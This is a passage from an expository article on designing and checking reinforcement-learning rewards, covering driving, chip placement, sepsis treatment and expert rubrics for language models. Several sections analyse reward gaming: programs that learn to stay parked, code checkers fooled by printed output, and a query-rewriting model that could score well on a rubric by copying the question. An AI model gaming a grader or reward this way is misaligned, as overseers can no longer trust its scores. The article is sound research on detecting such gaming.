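Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they think a team can avoid it by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or by adding carefully designed shaping. They also object that a penalty mild enough for a beginner is too mild for a competent driver, so the designer would have to keep raising it as the program improves. The true reward is part of the task description, and the task stays the same during training. They therefore suggest fixing the true penalty at a realistic level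 and adding a temporary shaping term that softens it early in training and is gone by the end. The plan is reasonable, but they left it to later work to show that it succeeds in driving.

*DriveMind* (2025) reports simulations in which programs whose only reward was a penalty for collisions ended up at close to zero speed. They earned nothing for making progress, so a parked car had the highest possible return, and the programs had correctly learned the wrong task. This result therefore supports the objection less than it seems to. Another reward in the same comparison favoured smooth driving and had large safety penalties. It produced comfortable but often overly cautious driving, which is closer to what the objection predicts.

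### True reward and shaping

The *true reward* measures the results that people want, such as arriving, avoiding injuries and saving fuel, while shaping only guides the program towards those results. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers included shaping, and thought two more arguably did. The programs received extra reward for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping the steering straight or not changing lanes.

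Avoiding lane changes is usually good advice, but a penalty for them also applies when a car moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. A fuel cost measures a real result, but it can also discourage a good action, such as accelerating out of danger. If the weights are right, however, avoiding the collision far outweighs the fuel. A lane-change penalty has no right weight, because nobody cares about lane changes for their own sake.

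Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. In *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, the researcher gives every state a score Φ, such as minus the distance to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With γ = 1, the extras along a trajectory add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), whatever happens in between. A step towards the goal earns a point and a step back loses it, so a program can't collect points by stepping back and forth. According to Knox's slides, people often overlook the assumptions behind the proof. Researchers can also fade the shaping out during training.

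Eight of the papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used shaping, and none of them separated it from the true reward or discussed any guarantee of this kind. Two acknowledged that they used shaping, and one of those reported that it made cars stick to the centre of the track when another line would have been faster. Mixing shaping with the true reward also makes failures harder to diagnose. If a trained car crashes often, a reader can't tell whether the algorithm learned badly or the reward made crashing worthwhile.

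Knox and colleagues recommend writing the true reward and the shaping reward as separate functions and reporting the return from each. This also gives the expert less to check, because she only has to approve the true reward. She can leave the shaping to the researcher as long as it is guaranteed not to change the optimal policy or disappears by the end of training.

### Driving rewards since 2021

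The ten papers in the detailed group date from 2017 to 2020. Nobody seems to have repeated the calculations on a comparable set of newer rewards, so the share that would fail today is unknown.

Many of these habits persist. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, still finds poorly shaped rewards throughout the field. Researchers usually merge several objectives into one number and test only a few hand-designed versions. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) adds a continuous penalty for risk, so that a simulated car gets feedback before a collision, and reports more reliable route completion as a result. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes combining rule-based rewards, such as time to collision and smoothness,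 with rewards learned from human preferences or from models that interpret images and text. Learned rewards can fail the same tests, and Knox and colleagues suggest running the tests on them too.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the usual sum of reward terms with a single measure, the percentage of the route completed. Speeding and other minor violations reduce the points for that step, and a collision ends the drive. In simulation with small training batches, programs trained on the older Roach reward scored 34 on a 100-point benchmark, while those trained on the simple reward scored 21. With batches four times as large, the Roach reward led to a score of 2 and the simple reward to 38. After training on 300 million samples, the program with the simple reward reached 64. This is good evidence that a driving program can learn without detailed hints, at least if it gets enough data.

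The simple reward still fails the preference test, because it ranks a crash above staying parked. A complete route earns 100 points, and a collision ends the drive and subtracts only 1 point, so a crash halfway earns 49 and a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small so that the program does not lose points by starting to drive early in training. The benchmark ranks the two outcomes the same way, because a parked car completes none of the route. The small penalty is sensible for winning a simulated benchmark, but the return would not show whether the program is safe enough to drive a real car.

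### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Designers often write a reward, train a program, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

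The method catches blatant loopholes, which may be why Knox and colleagues found none in the driving papers. But it changes the problem statement to suit one attempt at solving it. They accept it in two cases, for tuning a separate shaping term and for correcting the true reward when the designer has learned something about what she wants by observing a program's behaviour.

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward function that suits one learning setup also suits another. In their simulation, a program acts for 200 steps at a time in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The program is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. Its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A reward function in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and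 thirst, so they could try thousands of them. They allowed nine values for each number, removed the combinations that obviously favour standing at the water, and kept 5,196.

They trained ten programs for each combination of reward function and setup, then ranked the reward functions by the true score the programs collected during training. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. Ignoring ties, this means that a reward function that beat another under the first discount also beat it under the second about 54% of the time, little better than chance. Some disagreement is natural, since the discount changes which behaviour is best. But changing only the learning rate, which controls how strongly the program reacts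 to each new experience, gave a correlation of just 0.11.

Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 reward functions that people had written for the task. The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One function produced an average total of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. In five of the six pairs of algorithms, the two algorithms had different best functions. In the sixth pair, the best function for both was the true score with no shaping. These totals include the early part of training, so they partly measure how fast a program learned rather than how well it finally behaved.

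In their observation study, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to solve the same task. Seventeen were doctoral students, and the others included master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four grid.

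Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward function that described the task incorrectly in at least one layout. The share of functions that worked fell from 83% when food and water were in neighbouring corners to 47% when they were as far apart as possible.

The recordings suggest why. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each situation was on its own, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number looks reasonable, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the program happens not to get thirsty on the way. It earns about 2.7 points walking there, 10 while eating for ten steps, and −9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The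 trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, compared with 0.3 per step for drinking.

An expert can help catch this mistake without doing the arithmetic. She names the laziest behaviour she can think of, and the researcher adds up the reward it would earn over a whole trajectory.

Nearly all the participants (97%) used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone. Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards. The 22 had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. A participant counted as overfitting if an earlier function beat the final one by 20,000 points with any of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 rounds of training, 20,000 points amounts to four more well-fed steps out of every 200. This threshold seems rather low, so I would put more weight on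 the 53% than on the 68%. Some differences were much larger, though. One participant dropped a function that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted another that scored 1,031.

Participants in the study had an hour to solve one toy task, so its error rates won't carry over to professional teams. Those teams have more time and can ask colleagues, but their tasks are harder and rarely have a known true score.

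The gap between the easy and hard layouts fits an argument in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so a program should treat the reward as evidence of what they want and act cautiously in situations they may not have considered.

Domain experts without AI training may be better at working with reward functions than researchers expect. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that people without AI expertise could write and interpret simple reward functions about as well as they could goals, though they strongly preferred goals. This is a reason to let experts read the reward values themselves, although it doesn't show that the reward functions people wrote were usually right.

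### Automating the checks

Abouelazm and colleagues object that the eight checks are manual and hard to carry out in a domain as complex as driving. For example, they say nobody can do the loophole check by hand, because it would mean going through everything that happens in traffic. They propose an automatic framework that would start with existing software for generating dangerous traffic situations.

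They are right about loopholes, but the objection is weaker against the preference and indifference tests, which take about a page of arithmetic and together found at least one fault in each of the nine driving rewards. If a program crashes in a generated situation, someone still has to compute whether the reward favoured the crash or the program had learned badly.

Automatic checks are easier where software can produce answers that are certain to be wrong. Some language models learn from an automatic checker, such as a script that tests the code they write. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* the checker (feeding it many unusual or malformed answers) before any model trains on it. A faulty checker may run only the tests that the model can see, or accept printed output as proof that a program works. Fuzzing is in effect the preference test on a large scale, because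 a wrong answer should never score as well as a right one. Driving has few cases with such clear labels beyond collisions and broken traffic laws.

Other researchers have automated the trial and error. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), AI agents write the code for driving rewards, and the system judges each reward by how often the resulting program completes its task. *RDA* (2026) defines the best reward as the one whose trained policy scores highest under a given learning algorithm. Automation may save a great deal of work, but under this definition the best reward depends on one algorithm, which is the dependence Booth and colleagues warn about. The result is also only as good as the score, so the expert has to check the score instead of the reward.

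Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, automate part of the design but leave the judgments to people. The designer lists the task's objectives and repeatedly asks why each one matters. Avoiding traffic, for instance, matters because it saves time. She then chooses measurable outcomes, such as trip duration, and an algorithm uses a map of causes and effects to remove redundant ones. To set the weights, the method generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes and a person chooses the better one in each pair, as one might choose between saving ten minutes and saving five dollars. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining combinations of weights, so for a given precision, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

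Shi and Knox ensure that the answers never contradict each other by asking only questions that the earlier answers leave open. But if a tired expert gives one wrong answer, the method discards the correct weights for good, and no later answer can reveal the mistake. Shi and Knox say little about this problem, which a team could guard against by repeating a few of the early questions the next day.

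## Measuring how closely a reward matches expert preferences

Most pairs of trajectories are harder to rank than one that ends in a crash and one in which the car stays parked. A driving instructor may have to think about whether a slow, hesitant drive is better than a quick one with two hard stops, and a colleague may disagree with her. A team that collects many such judgments can calculate how closely a reward function matches them. It can also use them to train a reward function instead of writing one by hand.

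### Collecting an expert's rankings

An expert usually watches video clips of two trajectories and picks the better one. She should not see the returns, because they would show which clip the reward function scores higher.

The choice of clips matters at least as much as their number. If every clip shows competent driving, the rankings can't expose a reward function that favours crashes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, therefore recommend using different kinds of trajectories. They took four each from low, medium and high score ranges, using simulated programs whose training they had stopped early. These programs may never produce the cases that most worry an expert, such as a car that never leaves its parking space, so a team should add those by hand.

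Both clips in a pair should start from the same situation, or the expert ends up comparing an easy drive with a hard one. Different starts also allow potential-based shaping to change how the reward function ranks the clips. Over a trajectory that never ends, shaping changes the return by −Φ(first state), where Φ is the shaping score. Two such trajectories that start in the same state have their returns changed by the same amount, so their ranking is unaffected. Muslimani and colleagues prove that if the starting states differ, some choice of Φ reverses the ranking, although the best policy stays the same.

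Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, but an expert who sorts them needs only about 30 comparisons, because if she prefers A to B and B to C, the team can infer that she prefers A to C. To test how well a small set works, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions for a version of Booth and colleagues' grid world with food and water. They scored each function on a small set of trajectories and on a set of 1,200, then compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. With 12, the correlation also varied a good deal from one draw of trajectories to the next. Going from 12 to 25 therefore seems worth the expert's time, and a task with more variety than a grid of 16 squares probably needs more than 25.

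Ranking small groups of clips also saves time. In one experiment from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), experts watched 79 simulated car races, divided into 21 groups of three to five races with a single type of car per group. They ranked the races in each group from most aggressive to most timid, which produced 118 pairwise comparisons.

An expert also needs to be able to answer "these are equally good" or "I can't tell" instead of choosing. Only the first is a judgment about the task, so the team should record it as a tie and leave out pairs that get the second answer. Forcing a choice in either case adds noise to the data.

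At least two experts should rank some of the same clips without seeing each other's answers, and each should judge a few pairs twice. If an expert often reverses her own judgments, a reward function that nearly always agrees with her has probably been fitted to her mistakes. If two experts rank every pair that involves hard braking differently, they disagree about the task itself, and the team should resolve this before measuring a reward function against either expert's rankings.

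For experts who give grades instead of rankings, researchers often measure agreement with *weighted kappa*:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two experts' grades) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means identical grades, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Because the gaps are squared, a disagreement of three grades counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

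### The trajectory alignment coefficient

The *trajectory alignment coefficient* is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties. It compares the expert's ranking with the ranking by return:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward function rank in the same order.
- Q is the number they rank in opposite orders.
- X₀ is the number of pairs with equal returns where the expert has a preference.
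- Y₀ is the number of pairs that the expert calls equal but whose returns differ.

Like Kendall's correlation, σ runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it is the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. The researcher has to compute the returns with the discount factor used in training. To compare two experts, she can replace the reward function's ranking with the second expert's.

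For example, take four outcomes of a drive: a success, a 90/10 mixture (a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes), a parked car and a crash. Suppose an expert ranks them in that order, as someone testing a small robot car on a closed track might. Now suppose a reward function gives 10 for a success, 5 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. The mixture is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, so the reward function swaps only the last two outcomes. It agrees with the expert on five of the six pairs:

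σ = (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) ≈ 0.67

A car trained on this reward gains by setting off even if it is certain to crash, although the score looks fair. The table also includes three more reward functions and a cautious expert, who ranks the parked car above the mixture.

| Return for success, parked, crash | Return for the mixture | Score with the tolerant expert | Score with the cautious expert |
|---|---|---|---|
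| 10, 0, 5 | 9.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 10, 0, −50 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10, 0, −100 | −1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Three reward functions with different errors all score 0.67. With the tolerant expert, the reward of 5 for a crash ranks a guaranteed crash above staying parked, while the penalty of 100 only makes the car too careful. With the cautious expert, the penalty of 50 lets the car take too much risk. Muslimani and colleagues give this last case as their example. A reward function that treats a crash and a parked car as equal scores 0.91 with the tolerant expert, because a tie lowers the score less than a reversed preference does.

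The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, however serious the error, so a single serious error lowers the score less as the number of trajectories grows. With 12 trajectories, a reward function that swaps only the crash and the parked car agrees with the expert on 65 of 66 pairs and scores 0.97. A team should therefore read the list of disagreements along with the score. The expert can also mark in advance the pairs that no acceptable reward function may reverse.

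The score also drops when the expert judges some pairs equal. Returns are rarely exactly equal, so a reward function can match all her other preferences and still score below 1. The team can reduce this effect by treating returns within a small margin as tied.

### Two studies with practitioners

In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven people with research experience in reinforcement learning compared pairs of reward functions for the simulated grid world and chose the one in each pair that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 clips. Each participant worked with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of where the rankings differed. They picked the function that trained better programs 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with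 the plot as well. They also rated the work as less demanding.

This study took its "expert" ranking from a formula, the task's true score, not from a person. The same score determined which reward function counted as better, so the coefficient had a large built-in advantage. The better function was also much better in most pairs. In 11 of the 12, programs trained on the worse function were fed for fewer than two steps out of 200 on average, compared with roughly 30 to 50 for the better one. Even so, more than half of the participants did no better than guessing when they had only the reward functions. The study is therefore better evidence that practitioners struggle to read reward functions than that the coefficient would help with a real expert's rankings.

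In the more demanding 2026 study, another 11 practitioners tuned eight weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. The weights covered features such as distance to the pad, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely. All the participants saw an expert's choices on 15 pairs of clips and, after every change to the weights, the returns of both clips in each pair. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues then trained programs on each final reward function and ran 125 landing attempts. The average success rate was 0.63 for the group that saw the coefficient and 0.20 for the group that didn't.

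The p-value of 0.0416 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the group with the coefficient did better. A two-sided test on the same results gives about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The groups were so small that one more success among the five people without the coefficient could have made the difference non-significant. Results also varied widely within each group. Four of the five people without the coefficient produced rewards that never led to a landing on the pad, while the fifth reached 99%. With the coefficient, three people reached at least 99%, and the others got 60%, 17% and 0%.

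The individual results also show that the coefficient predicts performance only loosely. One reward function scored 0.62 and led to a landing on the pad every time, while another scored 0.68 and never did. A third, which gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, scored 0.73, but programs trained with it landed on the pad only 17% of the time. That reward describes the goal quite well, but it probably gives an untrained program too little to learn from. Because the coefficient measures only agreement about what is good, a team still has to test whether a program can learn from the reward.

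A member of the research team played the expert and judged 148 pairs of clips from the video alone. When both clips showed failures, they preferred a quick crash to hovering before an inevitable crash, because it saved fuel. That preference is sensible in a simulator, but the owner of a real spacecraft might prefer hovering for the extra time. The study doesn't show how the coefficient performs with an outside expert whose preferences the researchers don't already know.

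### Training a reward on the rankings

Tuning the weights by hand took a lot of work even with the coefficient. Participants who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore tried using an algorithm to find the weights.

The coefficient can't guide such an algorithm directly because it only changes when a pair switches order. A small change to a weight usually switches no pair, so the algorithm can't tell whether it is moving in the right direction. *Soft-TAC* replaces the count with a smooth average over all the pairs:

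Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the expert prefers the first and −1 if she prefers the second. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and α sets how sharply it does so. With α = 1, a correctly ranked pair counts as 0.46 if the returns differ by half a point and 0.995 if they differ by three points. As α grows, every pair counts as nearly 1 or −1, and the average approaches the ordinary coefficient without ties. Training adjusts the reward function to maximize this average.

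Cross-entropy, the standard method for learning a reward from preferences, adjusts the reward function most strongly for the pairs it gets most wrong, while Soft-TAC gives those pairs almost no weight. If the reward function ranks a pair wrongly by five points, the adjustment is close to its maximum under cross-entropy but only about 0.0002 of the maximum under Soft-TAC with α = 1. Soft-TAC's low weighting helps when the expert has labelled a pair wrongly by mistake. Muslimani and colleagues built a small example with five comparisons, one of them deliberately mislabelled. Under cross-entropy, the wrong label kept undoing what the reward function had learned from the other four, while under Soft-TAC it soon had almost no influence.

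They also prove that, under certain assumptions, random labelling errors don't change the best solution as long as each label is more likely right than wrong. The proof assumes that some available reward function satisfies every correct preference, and it takes α to infinity, whereas the experiments used α = 1. A more practical worry is that the algorithm can't distinguish a labelling error from a rare but correct judgment. If only one pair in the data compares a crash with a parked car, and the reward function starts out badly wrong about it, Soft-TAC may fail to correct the error on the pair that matters most. The list of pairs that must not be reversed is just as useful here for checking the reward function after training.

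The results depend on what the team compared the learned rewards with. In Lunar Lander, success again meant landing on the pad. Training on rewards learned from the 148 pairs gave a success rate of 0.70 with Soft-TAC and 0.50 with cross-entropy, but the difference was too small to be statistically clear with ten training runs each. Training on the simulator's own hand-written reward gave 1.00. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the team used the simulator's built-in score. Programs trained on rewards learned from people's ratings scored about 1,000 points with either method, compared with 2,540 for programs trained on the built-in score.

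Soft-TAC did better in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where fast driving was measured by lap time. The average best lap was 271 seconds with Soft-TAC, 278 with cross-entropy and 276 with the default reward. But the algorithm had to learn only one weight, and the preferences were generated automatically from lap times. For aggressive driving, where experts had ranked the races, Soft-TAC learned a collision penalty close to zero. The cars left the track and hit other cars more often than under the default reward, without finishing in clearly better positions. Soft-TAC had learned the preference it was given, and more collisions can be expected when experts are asked to judge races by how aggressive the driving is.

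### Expert layouts as preferences in chip design

Chip designers place large blocks, such as memories, on a chip before software fills in the smaller parts. Reinforcement learning programs for this task usually get a reward for keeping the estimated wire length between blocks low. Experts also consider factors that are hard to put into a formula, such as how data flows through the chip, how much dead space is left and whether there are awkward notches. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured how well the wire-length reward matches experts' preferences and tried to learn a better reward from finished layouts.

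Researchers collected 50 expert-assisted layouts for each of two public benchmark chips. A finished layout doesn't show the order in which the expert placed the blocks, so they assumed an order and turned each layout into a sequence of moves. They trained one reward function on these sequences as demonstrations and another on preferences, assuming that the expert's position for a block is better than a random legal one. At each step of an expert layout, they checked whether a reward function ranked the expert's position above a sample of random ones.

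| Chip design | Wire-length reward | Learned from demonstrations | Learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 (used in training) | 54% | 77% | 99% |
| superblue1 (used in training) | 12% | 78% | 100% |
| ariane136 (new, similar to ariane133) | 45% | 64% | 99% |
| superblue18 (new, unlike superblue1) | 14% | 38% | 9% |

An untrained model put the expert's position first between 2% and 9% of the time, so on the two superblue designs the wire-length reward was only a little better than chance. This shows that a program rewarded for wire length alone is solving a different problem from the expert. Experts may still consider wire length, since a position can be good without being the shortest option.

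Chen and colleagues also used chip-design software to measure the quality of complete layouts, without manufacturing the chips. On ariane133, the program trained on wire length produced shorter wires than the expert (7.2 metres against 7.7) but worse timing, with a total timing shortfall of 3,760 nanoseconds against the expert's 2,767. On superblue1, its layout was worse on both measures, with 139 metres of wire against the expert's 108. Its reward estimated wire length from the large blocks, and the full wiring came out longer. Training on the learned rewards gave better timing than training on wire length on both chips, but did not match the expert's timing on ariane133.

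Close agreement with the expert's moves did not guarantee a good layout. On ariane133, the preference-based reward agreed with the expert 99% of the time, yet its layout broke 59 design rules. The expert's layout broke 17, and the layout from the demonstration-based reward, which agreed only 77% of the time, broke 18. Chen and colleagues attribute the preference-based layout's worse routing and timing to overfitting. The random alternatives may be part of the reason, because an expert's choice is much easier to tell from a random position than from one that is nearly as good.

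On superblue18, by contrast, the preference-based reward agreed with the expert no more often than chance but still led to a layout with better timing than the wire-length reward did. Checking a reward against individual expert moves can therefore make it look better or worse than it is. Chip designers have the advantage of being able to measure the finished layout with software, and they should use these measurements to test any reward meant to copy an expert.

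### Preferences drawn from clinical notes

Intensive care has no such software, and physicians have little time to rank patient histories. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, tried to get preferences from something physicians write anyway, the summary of a patient's stay at discharge. In this retrospective study of 25,370 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, a language model read each summary and graded the patient's course from 1 to 5:

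1. death after a sudden decline, possibly with something that treatment could have changed
2. death after a long or largely irreversible decline
3. survival with severe lasting harm, such as new dependence on dialysis
4. survival with partial recovery
5. survival with good recovery

If two stays had different grades, the team treated the one with the higher grade as preferred. They gave more weight to pairs with a large gap in grades and to summaries that described the sepsis treatment in detail. They then trained a reward function to give the preferred stay the higher return.

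Unlike the AI Clinician's reward, this scale separates full recovery from survival on permanent dialysis. But it also contains value judgments, such as ranking a sudden death below a slow one. That ranking makes sense as a judgment of the care but may not match what patients or families would prefer.

To check the language model, three clinicians from the research team independently graded 150 summaries. Their weighted kappa was 0.917 with each other and 0.910 with the model, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. This is a good result, but part of it is easy to achieve because a summary normally makes clear whether the patient died, which is enough to separate grades 1 and 2 from the rest. Neighbouring grades are harder to tell apart, and weighted kappa penalises mistakes between them least. The clinicians also graded summaries rather than the measurements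 and doses that the reward function receives, so their agreement doesn't show whether the reward function is right.

Tan and colleagues compared the reward with simpler ones based on survival, organ failure or vital signs. Its returns correlated more strongly with the number of days without organ support in the first week than a survival-only reward's did (rank correlation 0.48 versus 0.38). They correlated slightly less strongly with death in hospital (−0.57 versus −0.64), as one would expect when the comparison is a reward based only on survival.

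The researchers also trained a policy on each reward and calculated how far each past patient's doses were from the policy's recommendations. Patients whose treatment was closer to the new policy's recommendations came out of shock sooner and spent more days without organ support. Similarity to the new policy was linked to survival about as strongly as similarity to the survival-only policy. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, but the effects were smaller.

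The team acknowledges that these are associations. The new policy recommends little treatment for mildly ill patients, who tend to receive little treatment and recover quickly anyway. Adjusting for initial severity removes only part of this problem. The team also reports that patients whose treatment differed more from the policy's recommendations received more drugs and fluids. This is weak evidence of efficiency, because a dose far from a low recommendation must be a higher one.

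The summary also covers the whole hospital stay, while the trajectory covers at most 72 hours around the diagnosis of sepsis. If a patient recovers from sepsis and then has a stroke in the second week, her low grade counts against treatment decisions that had nothing to do with the stroke. A physician could look for such cases by reading the pairs in which the reward function and the grades disagree most.

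### Expert rubrics for language models

There is often no automatic test for a language model's answer, and experts can't grade the millions of answers that training may require. User ratings, which have also served as a reward in ChatGPT, are cheap to collect but reflect what users like. An alternative is a *rubric*, a list of criteria written with experts, which another language model uses to grade answers automatically.

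Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, published a pipeline of this kind in October 2026. They work at the investment company Vanguard and wanted to train a small language model to rewrite users' questions as better search queries. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Experts grade about 100 rewritten questions as 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the documents found answer the question, and explain their grades.
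2. The team turns the explanations into a rubric with weighted criteria.
3. The team checks the automatic grader against the experts' grades.
4. The model trains on the grader's scores, combined with a measure of how well its queries find documents that contain the answer.

The rubric has four criteria: keeping the user's intent (weight 0.35), naming the important people, places and dates (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being a clean query (0.15). The grader gives the query 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion, and the rubric score is the weighted average of the points divided by two. A query with 2, 1, 1 and 2 points scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. The rubric score makes up between 15% and 45% of the full reward, and the search measure makes up the rest.

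Graded scores matter because the training algorithm generates eight rewrites of each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each rewrite has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time. In a test before training, only 6.5% of groups had any difference in reward under such a pass-or-fail score. A graded search measure raised this to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44%.

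Most of the extra signal therefore came from the search measure, but results improved on the user's original question only when the reward also included the rubric. With the full reward, an answer appeared in the top three documents for 74.0% of test questions, compared with 71.9% with the search measure alone and 68.0% with the pass-or-fail reward. Searching with the original question also gave 71.9%. Pass-or-fail training had made searches worse, so about four of the six points gained over it only make up for that loss. The full reward's gain over the original question is about two points.

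The test used general-knowledge questions with known answers rather than financial ones. The search measure is calculated by searching the documents for those answers. In a field without a list of correct answers, a team would have to replace the part of the reward that depends on them, which is at least 55% of the total.

Checking the automatic grader is the most important step for the experts, but Bansal and colleagues describe it only briefly. They required the grader to rank strong rewrites above weak ones in the same order as the experts, but report no figure for agreement. They describe the grades used in the check as held out, but they also took examples for the grader's instructions from the same set of 100. A stricter check would use new cases, report weighted kappa for each criterion, and compare it with the agreement between two experts, as the sepsis study did.

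Even an accurate grader can reward the wrong thing, because this rubric judges the query rather than the documents it finds. If the model copies the user's question word for word, it keeps the intent and the names and usually produces a clean query. With 2, 2, 1 and 2 points, the copy would score 0.875 without improving anything. The weak examples that the grader had to rank low included verbatim copies, and the search measure also reduces the reward for satisfying the rubric without improving the search. But a search measure can be gamed too. A model trained only to get answers into the top ten documents scored 69.0% on the top three, which was worse than the original question. With the rubric added, models trained the same way reached about 73.6%.

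*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) surveys this problem more broadly. Language models used as graders tend to prefer their own outputs, and the order of two answers can affect their judgments. As the model being graded changes during training, its answers also become less like those a trained reward model learned from. A grader that agreed with experts before the graded model was trained may therefore stop agreeing with them afterwards.

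Bansal and colleagues tested whether the model was gaming the rubric by having two other language models grade the final answers without it. The average grade rose from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the model searched for three documents. This rise is reassuring but small, and the two judges may miss the same problems as the original grader because they are also language models. The paper reports no expert grades for the trained model's queries. Having experts grade another 100 after training, without seeing the automatic scores, would take about as much work as the first step. If the automatic scores had risen but the experts' grades had not, the model would have learned to satisfy the rubric without getting better at the task.

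## Checking that states and actions contain what experts use to decide

Before an intensive care physician changes a dose, she can look at the patient's skin, ask the nurse about the last hour and remember how the patient responded yesterday. A program has only the variables in its state. If those variables leave out a fact she relies on, the program can learn a bad policy even with accurate data and a sensible reward function. It can also learn a bad policy if the actions in its data don't match what the staff did.

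### Comparing the state with an expert's questions

The researcher takes real cases up to the moment of a decision, shows the expert only the variables in the program's state, and asks what else she would want to know before acting. For each fact she names, the researcher asks which value would change her decision, since people often ask for information they wouldn't use. The researcher and the expert then look for each fact in the data. It may already be in the state, or the researcher may have left it out even though the hospital records it, which is easy to fix. It may also be recorded too late to use, or never recorded.

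Experts forget to mention things they notice automatically, so the second step uses pairs of cases. The researcher looks for two patients whom the system represents identically but who received different treatment from the staff or had very different outcomes. The expert reads both full records up to the decision, without seeing what the staff did next, and says how she would treat each patient. If her answers differ, she identifies the fact that led her to choose different treatments.

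Pairs found this way make the problem look more common than it is, so some should be chosen at random. If the expert would treat the patients differently in 6 of 30 random pairs, the true share of such pairs is probably between 10% and 37%. This estimate is rough, but it's enough to show that the state needs improvement.

How a researcher groups patients can change which treatments a policy recommends. In the retrospective study *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues sorted the measurements of 19,275 sepsis patients into 100 clusters and trained a policy that saw only the current cluster. They then repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, and policies based on 200 clusters agreed with it on 14%. There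 were 25 possible treatments, so some of the disagreements may have been between similar doses, but physicians would still have reason to distrust advice that depends this much on a random starting point.

McFadden and colleagues tested the effect of separating merged states in a program that looks for cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in someone else's web page. The original state used a single value for several kinds of page element, such as images and videos, so the program couldn't tell some of its own test inputs apart. They gave each kind its own value, which increased the state from 47 numbers to 53, and retrained the program on deliberately vulnerable web applications.

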